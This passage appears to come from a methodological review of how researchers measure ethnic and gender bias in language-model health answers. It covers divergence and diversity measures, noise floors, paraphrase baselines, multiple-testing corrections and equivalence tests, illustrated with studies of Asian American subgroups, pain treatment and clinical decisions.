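The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how different two sets of shares are. If *p* and *q* are the shares for two groups, and *m* is the average of the two, the formula is

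JSD(*p*, *q*) = ½ KL(*p*, *m*) + ½ KL(*q*, *m*)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of shares departs from another:

KL(*p*, *m*) = Σ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ / *m*ᵢ)

The sum runs over all clusters. With base-2 logarithms, the result is in bits and ranges from 0, when the groups have identical shares, to 1, when they have no clusters in common.

Suppose there are three clusters, covering diabetes, cancer and mental health. The reference group's shares are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and another group's are (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), so the averages are (0.4, 0.3, 0.3).

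- For the reference group, KL is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.4) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.3) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.3), which is 0.1610 + 0 − 0.1170 = 0.0440.
- For the other group, KL is 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.4) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.3) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.3), which is −0.1245 + 0 + 0.1660 = 0.0415.

The divergence is the average of the two, about 0.043 bits. This is small, even though the group has twice the reference group's share of mental health topics. The study does not state the base of its logarithms, and natural logarithms would give 0.030 for the same example. So its published values can be compared with one another, but not directly with the 0.043 here.

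The researchers also report the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors and not on their lengths.

### Correspondence analysis

Correspondence analysis turns a table of counts or shares into a map. Here, the table has a row for each cluster and a column for each group. The method compares every entry with the value it would have if all groups had the same mix of topics. It then places groups close together if their mixes differ from the average in similar ways.

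If the map keeps all its dimensions, the squared distance between groups *g* and *h* is

Σ (*g*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ)² / *r*ᵢ

where *g*ᵢ and *h*ᵢ are the two groups' shares of cluster *i*, and *r*ᵢ is the average share across all groups. Dividing by *r*ᵢ gives rare clusters more influence. If two groups differ by 5 percentage points on a cluster with an average share of 25%, this adds 0.01 to the squared distance. The same difference on a cluster with an average share of 1% adds 0.25. A group with a few topics that hardly any other group has can therefore end up far from everyone else, even if most of its topics are ordinary.

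The map also includes the clusters, so the researchers could see which were most closely tied to each group. For both Chinese and Korean Americans, the two closest clusters were one on eye examinations and one that mixed kidney disease, high blood pressure and diabetes. The Indian group's closest clusters covered thyroid and digestive disorders, bone health, and vitamin deficiency. For Bangladeshi Americans, the closest cluster covered mental health and stigma. Nine groups, including the Vietnamese, Hmong and Nepalese, had the same three closest clusters, two of which were about finding suitable health care rather than a disease.

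Some clusters may reflect the phrasing of the answers more than their health content. The researchers describe the cluster closest to the Japanese and Okinawan groups as about obesity. Its ten typical words include "obesity", but also "concerned", "include", "american", "issues" and "important". Most of these echo the prompt, which asked for important health issues to be concerned about. The cluster is probably mostly opening sentences that restate the question and name a few conditions. If so, the way the model began its answers contributed to the distance between groups.

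### How close each group was to "Asian American"

The table gives the results for five of the 21 groups. A high tau, or a low number on any of the other measures, means that a group is close to the reference group.

| Group | Kendall's tau | Rank distance | Cosine distance | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Distance on the correspondence map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.77 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
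| Korean | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Bangladeshi | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Filipino | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 2.46 |
| Indian | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 1.31 |

The Chinese, Korean and Taiwanese groups are close to the reference group on every measure. This is the study's most consistent finding about similarity, since it holds for both the headings and the topics.

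The measures give conflicting results for the other three groups. By tau, which compares the order of conditions, the Indian group is the farthest from the reference group. By cosine distance it is the third closest of the 21, and by Jensen–Shannon divergence it ties for fifth closest. On the correspondence map it is among the more distant groups. Whether a researcher concluded that the model treats Indian Americans as a special case would therefore depend on whether they used only tau or only the divergence.

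The Filipino group is the most distant on the correspondence map and among the most distant by divergence. According to the study, its distances are among the largest on all measures, but its tau is mid-range and its cosine distance is the seventh smallest. The Bangladeshi group is the third closest on the map but ties for second most distant by cosine distance.

Tau and the Jensen–Shannon divergence can each show which of two groups is closer to the reference group. Excluding ties, the published figures give 199 pairs of groups to compare, and the two measures rank the groups in opposite order in 67 of them, about a third.

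The disagreement is less surprising because the measures are calculated differently. Tau depends on the order of the headings that two lists share. The divergence depends on how many topics BERTopic found on each subject, regardless of how often the model raised it. If the Indian answers put diabetes first and hepatitis B near the end, while the reference answers did the reverse, tau would fall. The divergence might hardly change, because both sets would still produce topics on both diseases. The correspondence map starts from the same topic shares as the divergence but gives extra weight to rare clusters, which could explain why the Filipino group stands out so much more on the map.

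The figures also don't show which gaps are larger than random variation would produce. For instance, the differences between the Chinese and Korean groups on the last two measures are too small to interpret without that information.

Balasuriya Mudiyanselage and colleagues suggest that geographic and cultural proximity may explain why East Asian groups tend to be closest to the reference group. But the distances measure differences in the text GPT-3.5 generated, not between the groups themselves. The pattern may also arise because much of the training text about "Asian Americans" was about Chinese Americans and a few other large or well-studied groups. The study did not examine the training data, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

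### Whether closeness is good

The researchers call the Chinese group the "most representative" of Asian Americans because its distances are so small, but a small distance can have several causes. The group's health needs may really resemble those of Asian Americans as a whole. The model's general answer may be based on the Chinese group, in which case it serves that group well and others less so. Or the model may have little information about the group and give a general answer instead.

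A large distance is just as ambiguous. It may reflect specific knowledge. For example, the model mentioned gallbladder disease for Indian Americans, and the researchers confirmed that this is a recognised concern for people of Indian origin. A large distance may also reflect a stereotype, or conditions in the country of origin, as the dengue fever on the Indonesian and Malaysian lists suggests.

The study's check for missing diseases found gaps both in the groups closest to "Asian American" and in those furthest from it, including stomach cancer for the Korean group and breast cancer for the Filipino group. Even allowing for mentions that the heading rule may have missed, being close to "Asian American" evidently did not prevent omissions.

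The reference answers may also be useful themselves, so a short distance to them doesn't necessarily mean an answer is poor. The cluster on kidney disease and diabetes has "south" and "asians" among its typical words, so some answers apparently mentioned a risk specific to South Asians. If the model included such warnings in its answers for "Asian Americans", a Pakistani American could have learned something useful even from the broad answer.

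Comparing each group's list with health data, instead of with a reference group's list, would be more informative. Researchers could rank conditions by how much more common each one is in a group than in the general population, and calculate tau between that ranking and the group's list. A high value would mean that the order of the model's list matches the group's actual risks. It also matters which entries make the Korean list resemble the "Asian American" one, which has hepatitis B second and "cancer" fourth. Hepatitis B is reasonable to include in both because it is a concern for Korean Americans, but the general entry "cancer" could leave a Korean American reader unaware that they should ask about stomach cancer.

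## Measuring how varied the answers are

Balasuriya Mudiyanselage and colleagues measured how wide a range of health problems a group's members would hear about, which the group's distance from "Asian American" does not show. They used three numbers for each answer and a count over all of a group's answers. These measures sometimes give opposite results because they describe variety at different levels.

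### Three levels of variety

Researchers can measure the range of conditions listed in a single answer and how much the list changes when someone asks the same question again. They can also count the distinct conditions that a model names across all the answers.

Two hypothetical models each answer a question four times. A repetitive model names diabetes, hepatitis B and cancer every time. A changeable model names only one condition per answer, but a different one each time: diabetes, hepatitis B, cancer, then depression. The repetitive model has more variety within each answer, so someone who asks only once learns more from it. The changeable model has more variety between answers and names four conditions overall, one more than the repetitive model.

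*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026), a review of what researchers mean by diversity in model outputs, also separates variety within an answer from variety between answers. According to the review, current models tend to put several perspectives into each answer, which leaves less variation from one answer to the next. If this holds for health questions, the first answer a person gets would contain most of what the model is ever likely to mention.

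### Simpson's diversity

Ecologists use Simpson's diversity to describe the mix of species in a habitat. The formula is

*D* = 1 − Σ *p*ᵢ²

where *p*ᵢ is the share of the total that belongs to category *i*. *D* is the probability that two random draws come from different categories, if the first item goes back before the second draw. A forest with only one kind of tree scores 0.

Balasuriya Mudiyanselage and colleagues calculated *D* for each answer, using the health conditions extracted from the headings as categories. In place of tree counts, they used the total length of the sentences that mention each condition. In the invented answer, the entries on cancer, hepatitis B and mental health are 15, 12 and 9 words long, including the headings. This gives shares of 0.42, 0.33 and 0.25 and a score of 0.65. Three entries of equal length would score 0.67.

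The score depends partly on writing style. A sentence counts towards a condition only if it contains the condition's name, so a separate sentence such as "It can damage the liver" would not count towards hepatitis B. A sentence saying that diabetes raises the risk of heart disease would presumably count towards both.

If an answer gives *n* conditions equal space, the formula simplifies to 1 − 1/*n*. Ten conditions score 0.900 and eleven score 0.909. Going from two conditions to three adds 0.167, but going from 20 to 21 adds only 0.002, so extra conditions barely change the score once a list is long.

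The measure does not detect repetition across answers. If the model gave the same answer 1,000 times, with equal space for each of ten conditions, every answer would score 0.900 and the average would also be 0.900.

Researchers could detect this by also applying the formula to all the answers combined, counting how often each condition is mentioned. The 1,000 identical answers would still score 0.900, while mentions spread evenly over 40 conditions would score 0.975. The further the combined score rises above the average score for single answers, the more the answers differ. The subgroup study compares only the scores of single answers.

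### Length, number of conditions and evenness

The table shows how the average answer for seven of the 21 groups differed from the average "Asian American" answer. The last column gives the number of distinct conditions across all of a group's answers.

| Group | Words per answer | Conditions per answer | Simpson's diversity | Distinct conditions over all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian American (reference) | – | – | – | 25 |
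| Indian | +35.1 | +1.18 | −0.0002 | 34 |
| Pakistani | +27.7 | +0.65 | −0.0004 | 29 |
| Nepalese | +17.1 | −0.18 | −0.0022 | 39 |
| Malaysian | +12.1 | −0.24 | −0.0033 | 27 |
| Burmese | −4.5 | −0.82 | −0.0023 | 40 |
| Hmong | −7.5 | −0.59 | −0.0013 | 40 |
| Vietnamese | −19.0 | −0.63 | −0.0012 | 26 |

On average, answers for Indian Americans were 54 words longer than answers for Vietnamese Americans and included nearly two more conditions. The study gives only the differences, not the averages, so it is unclear how large a part of an answer 54 words would be.

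The researchers suggest that information about Indian, Pakistani and Sri Lankan Americans may be easier to access because of population size, familiarity with English and cultural proximity. They did not test this, and population size doesn't explain the answer lengths well. Vietnamese Americans are one of the largest Asian groups in the United States, but the answers for them were the second shortest, after those for Laotian Americans. The answers for Sri Lankan Americans, a much smaller group, were 19 words longer than the reference answers.

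Longer answers did not always name more conditions. The Nepalese and Malaysian answers were longer than the reference answers but named slightly fewer conditions, though both differences are small enough to be due to chance. Word counts don't show whether the extra words explained symptoms and screening or were padding.

The differences in Simpson's diversity are tiny, the largest being 0.0033 for the Malaysian group. If the average reference answer scored 0.900, this would be like going from ten conditions given equal weight to about 9.7. The researchers report that eight groups had significantly lower diversity than the reference group, meaning chance alone would be unlikely to produce such differences. But with 1,000 answers per group, a difference can be statistically significant and still be far too small for any reader to notice.

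The Indian result is odd because the answers covered 1.18 more conditions, yet the score fell by 0.0002. If the reference answers averaged ten conditions with equal space for each, the extra conditions should have raised the score by about 0.011. Perhaps the longer Indian answers divided their words less evenly among the conditions, which would cancel out the increase. The way the researchers matched sentences to conditions could also have contributed.

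### Shorter lists but more conditions overall

Answers for the Burmese and Hmong groups named fewer conditions on average than answers for the reference group. But across all answers, each of these two groups had 40 distinct conditions, compared with 25 for the reference group. This can happen if the shorter lists varied more from one answer to the next.

If all of one group's answers list the same ten conditions, its total is ten different conditions. Another group could have a total of 40 even if each answer lists only nine, picked at random from those 40, and any two of its answers would share about two conditions on average. The real Burmese and Hmong answers were probably less extreme, with some conditions appearing in nearly every answer and many appearing rarely.

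Nineteen of the 21 groups had a higher total than "Asian American", but only seven groups had more conditions per answer. The reference answers seem to have been fairly long lists that repeated much the same conditions.

The total of 40 conditions is of little use to a Hmong American who asks once. They get a slightly shorter list than someone who asks as an "Asian American", and a relative who asks the same question may get a noticeably different one. A condition that appears in only five of 1,000 answers can be among the 40, but a person who asks once has a 0.5% chance of seeing it, and someone who asks ten times has about a 5% chance. This is a problem when the condition is a serious risk for the group, because nearly everyone misses the warning, but it is a good thing when the condition is irrelevant. The published lists give the order of the conditions but not how often each appeared,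 so readers can't tell which ones a typical user would see.

The totals also depend on what counts as a condition. Of the 24 entries on the Hmong list that are not on the reference list, only about five name an illness: infectious diseases, malnutrition, chronic pain and two overlapping entries for trauma. Many of the rest are topics such as "cultural practices" and "preventive care". "Chronic disease management", "chronic disease prevention" and "chronic disease prevalence" count as three separate entries. The Indian list has only 15 extra entries, but most are health problems, including thalassaemia (an inherited blood disorder), asthma and high cholesterol. If only illnesses were counted, the Indian list might well have more extra entries than the Hmong list.

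The levels are easy to mix up, and Balasuriya Mudiyanselage and colleagues do so in their conclusions. They describe the Nepalese group as having fewer identified conditions, although its total of 39 was the third highest. They also say the Filipino group had greater diversity, but its Simpson score was significantly below the reference group's, and its total of 26 was only one higher.

These figures do not show whether the answers were too uniform, because the study compares the model only with itself. Judging that would require a human standard, such as lists written by many different doctors for the same group.

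### Whether models make groups look too uniform

Other researchers have compared models with people, though on opinions and experiences rather than health information. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested four models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in the summer of 2023. They told each model to speak from the perspective of, for example, "an Asian person" living in America, and asked both the models and people from each group the same questions, on subjects such as immigration or what life is like for that group. The study covered 16 identities and 3,200 participants, with 100 answers per group from each source.

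The researchers measured the variety of each set of 100 answers in four ways:

- **Unusual wording:** the share of an answer's words and two-word phrases that appear in fewer than 5% of the other 99 answers.
- **Average distance:** how far apart two answers are in meaning, on average, when a language model has turned each into a vector.
- **Total variance:** how widely the vectors spread around their average.
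- **Number of positions:** how many points on a five-point scale, such as from liberal to conservative, the 100 answers cover.

All four models gave less varied answers than people did for nearly every group and measure. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of the five positions. When asked about being non-binary, the models often wrote about people ignoring their pronouns, as if everyone in the group used the same ones. One participant said they used both "he" and "they".

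The four measures are not fully independent. If all the vectors have length 1, average distance and total variance are mathematically equal, so their agreement would count as only one piece of evidence. But the measures of wording and number of positions don't depend on the vectors, and they mostly show the same pattern.

Raising the temperature did not make GPT-4's answers as varied as people's. At 1.4, the model matched people on unusual wording, but only because it had begun to write nonsense, and its answers were still less varied on the other three measures.

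The comparison may have been unfair, because the participants differed in age, region and much else, while the model received the same short description every time. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, gave models much more detail. Each prompt described a real participant in the World Values Survey, including their age, sex, country, religion and general outlook, and the model had to predict that person's answer to a survey question. Ziaei then compared the spread of the predicted and real answers, using the standard deviation.

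Ten of the eleven models still produced too little spread, from 58% of the human figure for GPT-4o to 87% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The exception, at 122%, was a version of Llama 3.1 that had not gone through post-training, the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and behave like an assistant. In a family of models built on that version, the first stage of post-training cut the spread to 59% of the human figure and improved accuracy by less than one percentage point. Chatbots use post-trained models, so post-training is probably one reason their answers vary too little.

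Training a model further on survey answers made it more accurate but made its answers less varied. The most accurate version kept half the spread of human answers overall, but only 11% for Nigeria, compared with at least 70% for the Western countries. Less varied answers can score higher on accuracy. Always choosing the most common answer in a country would show no variety, but it would be right 63.2% of the time, more often than any model Ziaei tested.

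Other studies also found that simulated people vary less in their answers than real people. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) found that in 40% of real American subgroups, more than 95% of members gave the same answer on abortion. When GPT-4 simulated the subgroups, this was true of 80% of them. In *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), a model trained on the results of social science experiments typically produced about half the spread of human responses, and for 28 outcomes it gave every simulated person the same response.

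It is less clear whether models describe some groups as more uniform than others. Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024) found that ChatGPT portrayed African, Asian and Hispanic Americans as more alike than White Americans. But most studies of this kind have used a second language model to turn texts into vectors, then measured how close together the vectors are. If the second model places texts about Asian Americans unusually close together, the group will look uniform even when the texts are varied.

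*Probability of Differentiation Reveals Brittleness of Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) asked GPT-4 for single words or short expressions, so that variety could be measured without vectors. It used the same formula as Simpson's diversity to measure variety across the repeated answers. Which group looked more uniform depended on the topic and the wording of the prompt. This casts doubt on any fixed ranking of groups, but not on the finding that models are less varied than people.

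Researchers also disagree about the differences between groups. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, found that models exaggerate them. Political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% in the simulated answers. Part of such an increase can come simply from less variation within groups. If the variance between groups is 1 and the variance within them is 9, group membership explains 10% of the total. Halving the standard deviation within groups cuts the variance within them to 2.25 and raises the share to 31%, even though the groups are no further apart. But Chen and colleagues also found that the models widened the gaps between groups two- to fourfold.

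*How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) reports the opposite, that groups with very different human answers often received similar simulated answers. Part of this conflict may arise because the study deliberately chose pairs of groups that disagreed strongly, so their differences had the most room to shrink.

This research is a reason to check health lists for uniformity, but it isn't evidence that uniform lists cause harm. A model misrepresents Korean Americans if it gives 100 simulated members of the group the same opinion on immigration. But 100 real Korean Americans would all need to hear that they have a raised risk of stomach cancer.

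### When more variety is worse

Dhingra uses the question of how to manage severe chronic pain to show that one answer can need both consistency and variety. The facts about drug interactions and dangerous doses should be the same every time, while the suggested treatments should range from medicines to therapy. Likewise, answers for Korean Americans can mention different lesser risks, but it would be a fault if half recommended asking about stomach cancer screening and half called it unnecessary.

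Rios-Sialer (2026) points out in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* that outputs can use a broad vocabulary and still convey essentially the same meaning, and argues that diversity is meaningful only relative to a stated context. For a health list, that context is what the person asking needs to know.

Simpson's diversity does not reflect that need, and it can give a well-judged answer a lower score. An answer that spends 60 words on stomach cancer and ten on each of nine other conditions scores 0.80, while an answer with ten equal entries scores 0.90. That gap is about 30 times the largest difference between any group and the reference group in the subgroup study, yet the uneven answer might serve a Korean American better.

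Irrelevant conditions may also lead readers to worry needlessly, ask for unnecessary tests or overlook the important conditions. Suppose one answer lists eight conditions that all matter to the group, and another lists the same eight plus four that don't. If each answer gives equal space to every condition it lists, the longer one has the higher Simpson score, 0.917 against 0.875, although a third of its entries are irrelevant. Counting only the relevant conditions would give both answers the same score of eight, but researchers would first have to establish which conditions are relevant to the group.

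## Telling group differences from random variation

Even if a model treats two groups alike, its answers for them can differ because of random sampling or a harmless change of wording. The analysis can also introduce differences, as the clustering may have done in the subgroup study.

Before attributing a difference to ethnicity, researchers need to know how much answers differ when nothing relevant has changed (the noise floor).

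### How often answers change on a rerun

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured how much the decisions of a model in the role of a clinician vary when the input stays the same. The model made six yes-or-no decisions about each of 16 invented patients, such as whether to admit them to hospital. The researchers ran every case ten times and compared the runs in pairs, and the decisions differed in 8.7% of the pairs. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the average rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither a model's size nor its developer predicted its rate.

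Setting the temperature to 0 reduces random variation but doesn't always eliminate it. At that setting, three of the four locally run models gave the same decisions every time, but a model hosted by a company still varied. Taking the majority decision from five runs reduced the main model's noise floor by 39%. Using the majority decision makes a test less noisy, but it also hides variation that real users would see, because they usually ask only once.

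Many studies report a flip rate, the share of cases in which the answer changes when only the patient's group changes. If a model says yes with probability *p* for one group and *q* for another, the chance that two single answers differ is

*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) = ½[2*p*(1 − *p*) + 2*q*(1 − *q*)] + (*p* − *q*)²

The two terms in square brackets are the noise floors for the two groups. If a model recommends asking about stomach cancer screening in 30% of answers for Chinese Americans and 40% for Korean Americans, the floors are 42% and 48%, which average 45%. The flip rate is 46%, so a real difference of ten percentage points raises it only one point above the average floor.

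The result can be even more misleading if researchers measure the floor for only one group. If the model recommends screening in 60% of answers for the first group and 70% for the second, the flip rate is again 46%, but the floor for the first group is 48%, so the answers appear to vary less between the groups than within the first. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore warn that a flip rate below the floor is not evidence of fairness.

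Counting the flips in each direction is more informative. In the example with 30% and 40%, 1,000 pairs of answers would include about 280 in which only the Korean American gets the recommendation and 180 in which only the Chinese American does. If the model treated the groups alike, the two numbers would be about equal, and chance would almost never produce a gap this wide. This method can also miss differences, because effects that favour one group in some cases and the other group in others can cancel out.

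### Why 1,000 answers are not enough

Collecting more answers reduces sampling noise, so smaller differences between groups become statistically significant. If a model mentions hepatitis B in 30% of 1,000 answers for one group, its share in 1,000 answers for another group has to differ by about 4 percentage points to be significant at the usual 5% level. With 100,000 answers per group, a difference of 0.4 points would be enough, though no reader would notice it.

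The calculation also leaves out wording, and a different prompt might reverse the difference. A more complete formula has a separate term for each kind of noise:

variance of a group's average = σ_w² / *k* + σ_s² / (*k* × *n*)

Here, *k* is the number of wordings and *n* is the number of answers to each. The standard deviation σ_w measures how much the average answer varies between wordings, and σ_s measures how much answers to the same wording vary.

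Suppose researchers compare the average length of answers for two groups. Answer length has a standard deviation of 8 words between wordings of a question and 40 words between answers to the same wording. The variance of the difference between the two averages is twice the variance of one group's average. The square root of this doubled variance is the standard error, which measures how far the observed difference typically falls from the true one.

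| Wordings × answers to each | Variance from wording | Variance from sampling | Standard error of the difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1,000 | 64 | 1.6 | 11.5 words |
| 1 × 1,000,000 | 64 | 0.0016 | 11.3 words |
| 20 × 50 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 3.1 words |
| 100 × 10 | 0.64 | 1.6 | 2.1 words |

Collecting a million answers instead of 1,000 barely reduces the error if they all come from a single wording. Spreading the original 1,000 answers over 20 wordings reduces the error by almost three quarters.

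An ordinary significance test on 1,000 answers to one wording would account only for sampling noise and give a standard error of 1.8 words. A difference of 5 words would then look highly significant, although it is less than half the true standard error.

The 8 words in this example are only the part of the wording effect that differs between groups. If a phrase makes every group's answers ten words longer, the added length cancels out when researchers subtract one group's average from another's. The subgroup study's shared prompt therefore protected it against effects that were equal across groups. It did not protect against a sentence that changed some groups' answers more than others', as the sentence about unspecified features might have done.

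In that study, answers for Bangladeshi Americans were 14 words longer than the reference answers, with a p-value below 0.0001. If the invented figures applied, that difference would be only 1.3 standard errors, which could easily arise by chance. The 35-word gap for Indian Americans would still stand out at about three standard errors. The real size of the wording effect is unknown because the study used only one prompt.

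### Paraphrases as a baseline

Replacing "Korean" with "Chinese", or "he" with "she", changes a prompt's wording as well as the person it describes, and models can react to any change in wording. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the effect of changing gender with the effect of paraphrasing, which rewords a prompt without changing its meaning.

One study used 919 multiple-choice questions from medical exams, all about diagnoses for which the patient's gender should not matter. One version of each question swapped every word that indicated gender. In another, a language model paraphrased one sentence, changing about as much text as the gender swap had. The smaller of two DeepSeek models changed its answer to 14.9% of the questions after the gender swap and to 14.1% after the paraphrase, a difference well within what chance could produce. Without the paraphrases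 for comparison, the 14.9% would have looked like strong evidence of gender bias.

The larger model changed fewer answers, 7.4% after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase. Here the difference was statistically significant, so gender did seem to have a separate effect, though a much smaller one than you would conclude from the 7.4% flip rate alone.

In a separate test, Yang and colleagues asked a small Llama model whether patients could look after themselves at home. Paraphrases that changed 5% of the text flipped 6% of the answers, and paraphrases that changed 60% flipped 14%. An edit would therefore look harmless if it were compared with a heavier paraphrase, or look like bias if the paraphrase were lighter.

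Yang and colleagues then revisited MedPerturb, a set of 100 patient descriptions. An earlier analysis of it had concluded that models were sensitive to patients' gender and style of writing. Yang and colleagues tested four changes to the descriptions: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding uncertain phrases such as "I think", and adding colourful language such as exclamations. Two Llama models made three decisions about each patient: whether they could manage at home, whether they needed to see a clinician, and whether they needed tests or a referral. Measuring the change in each decision in five ways gave 120 tests across the two models and four changes.

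Only five tests showed a significantly larger effect than the paraphrases. All five involved colourful language and the smaller model, and none involved gender.

The researchers also compared each change with sampling noise alone, collecting ten answers to each version of a prompt. The answers to the original and edited versions differed more than chance would explain in 14 of the 24 combinations of change, decision and model, but in 12 of those 14 the difference did not exceed the paraphrase baseline. A study that had only rerun its prompts would have reported many effects that a harmless rewording could also produce. However, the paraphrase comparison was stricter and used a different measure, which may explain part of the drop from 14 to two.

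### Can the baseline hide real bias?

Yang and colleagues checked that their test could detect an obvious effect, because a test that rejects nearly every apparent difference might be too strict. They swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The answers flipped in 87% of cases for the smaller Llama model and 96% for the larger one, far more than after a paraphrase.

The method also detected a real bias in another field. The researchers gave two Qwen models 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses and asked for each person's profession. Changing a man's biography to a woman's lowered the odds of "professor" by about 40%, with an extremely small p-value. But the models were usually so sure of the profession that this rarely changed the answer. For the larger model, the gender swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. Researchers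 who counted only changed answers could easily have dismissed this consistent bias.

This result points to a weakness in some of the other tests, which measure how much answers change but not in which direction. Suppose that mentioning a patient's race always makes "yes" slightly more likely, while a paraphrase makes it more likely in half of the cases and less likely in the rest. If the changes are the same size, these tests give both the same score, even though only the mention of race consistently favours one answer.

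Yang and colleagues used measures of this kind to re-examine DiscrimEval, a set of 70 scenarios about decisions such as whether to approve a request. Describing a person as Black instead of White multiplied the larger Llama model's odds of answering "yes" by about 2.7, but none of the 14 demographic comparisons exceeded the paraphrase baseline. Mentioning race therefore did not change the answers detectably more than rewording did. The comparisons don't show whether it pushed the answers more consistently in one direction, which is the main question for fairness.

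For pain treatment, the researchers did test whether differences went against minority patients. They compared Black and Asian patients with White patients, using 50 cases and three models, and none of the six comparisons showed significantly worse treatment than the paraphrase baseline. With so few cases, the tests could have missed a small bias.

A paraphrase can also accidentally change the meaning of a medical text, for example by making a symptom sound more serious. The baseline then includes some justified changes in the answers, which makes real effects harder to detect.

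Models can also be compared with doctors. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up from the MedPerturb team, compared five models with ten physicians. In cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same after a change of gender or tone, the physicians' average accuracy rose by 0.8 percentage points, while the models' fell by between 1.3 and 14.2 points.

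This does not contradict Yang and colleagues, because a model can be less stable than a doctor without being especially sensitive to gender, and the follow-up did not compare the edits with neutral paraphrases. The instability is a problem for patients either way, but if it affects every group equally, the remedy is a more reliable model rather than one that treats women or ethnic minorities differently.

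### Testing many groups at once

At the usual 5% level, about one test in 20 gives a significant result when there is no real difference. The subgroup study has 22 groups, including "Asian American", which makes 231 possible pairs. Testing every pair at 5% would produce about 12 false findings for each measure if the groups did not really differ. Balasuriya Mudiyanselage and colleagues avoided this by using Tukey's test, which requires a larger difference for significance when there are more groups to compare. The test does not account for the effect of prompt wording, because it estimates noise only from differences between answers to the one prompt.

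Other studies use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. Yang and colleagues applied it to batches of 12 tests, so a result needed a p-value below about 0.4% to count as significant. Another approach limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of significant results that are false positives.

The pain audit by Young and Matthews shows how much such corrections matter. They tested 17 models, some with more than one setting, for 24 configurations in all. The models assessed six cases of acute pain, and most also assessed 50 cases from Q-Pain, a public collection by a clinical expert. Each comparison paired a White man with a patient of another race or sex who had the same illness.

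Of 1,386 comparisons, 25 had a p-value below 5%, but none remained significant after correction for the false discovery rate across the whole study. When the correction was made separately for each configuration, type of cue and outcome, six differences remained significant. In all six, Black patients received higher pain ratings or more frequent opioid treatment, the opposite of the undertreatment found in research on human doctors. For instance, the DeepSeek model with reasoning switched on offered opioids to Black men about ten percentage points more often than to White men.

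The researchers also measured noise floors, or how often a model changes its decision when the same prompt is rerun. A noise floor is a fair baseline only if the reruns and the comparisons between patients use random seeds in the same way. On the six acute-pain cases with the patient's race and sex stated, Google's Gemma 3 changed its decision about strong opioids in 17.9% of reruns but only 5.7% of comparisons between patients, because the reruns used different seeds and the comparisons between patients used the same seed. When the seeds differed in both, the model changed its decision in 19.3% of comparisons between patients, close to the noise floor.

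Young and Matthews used one wording for each set of cases, so they had no paraphrase baseline. The six differences that remained significant after the narrower correction may therefore be due to how those prompts mentioned race. Other wordings might also reveal a disadvantage that these did not.

### Showing that answers are equal

A test may find no significant difference because it used too few answers or an unsuitable question. In a pilot for the pain audit, the case descriptions included the patient's own pain rating. Two of the four models copied that number in every answer, so the pilot could not have detected bias in them. The researchers removed the ratings from the main study, but one small Llama model still gave each acute-pain case the same score every time, whoever the patient was. Its lack of differences is therefore weak evidence that it is unbiased.

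An equivalence test can provide evidence that groups are treated nearly alike. Researchers first set a margin, the smallest difference that would matter. They then calculate a range of plausible values for the true difference, usually a 90% confidence interval. If the whole interval lies within the margin, they can call the groups' treatment equivalent by that standard. If only part of it does, the result is inconclusive, even if the observed difference is zero.

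Young and Matthews set the margin for pain ratings at one point on the 0-to-10 scale, half the change that is clinically meaningful for patients with chronic pain. They set the margin for opioid decisions at ten percentage points. They also checked how many of the 238 comparisons on the Q-Pain cases would pass with smaller margins.

| Outcome | Margin | Comparisons shown to be equivalent (of 238) |
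|---|---|---|
| Pain rating | 1 point | 238 |
| Pain rating | 0.25 points | 237 |
| Opioid offered | 10 percentage points | 229 |
| Opioid offered | 5 percentage points | 170 |
| High dose | 10 percentage points | 222 |
| High dose | 5 percentage points | 118 |

The evidence that pain ratings were equal is strong for these cases and this wording, but the evidence on opioids is weaker. For about half of the comparisons on high doses, the data could not rule out a difference of more than five percentage points. In the part of the study with only six cases and four models, the data could not rule out differences of about 20 points. Opioid offers also look equal partly because of the cases themselves. In nine of the 17 configurations tested on Q-Pain, the model offered the White man an opioid at least 95% of the time, so no other patient's rate could be more than five points higher.

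One study claimed equivalence without such a test. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) added a line to real patients' records stating that the patient was White, Asian or Black. A model reviewed each version three times, and a second model scored the reviews from 0 to 1. The average scores were 0.472, 0.474 and 0.471, with a p-value of 0.976, and the researchers concluded that accuracy was equivalent.

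That conclusion may well be right because the averages are close, but the p-value does not justify it. A rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that differences much larger than 0.03 are unlikely. Whether a difference of 0.03 is small enough to ignore is a medical question, and the researchers did not set a margin. Equal averages can also hide changes for individual patients. When the model reviewed the same record ten times, a patient's highest and lowest scores differed by 0.55 on average.

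### Studies that found large differences

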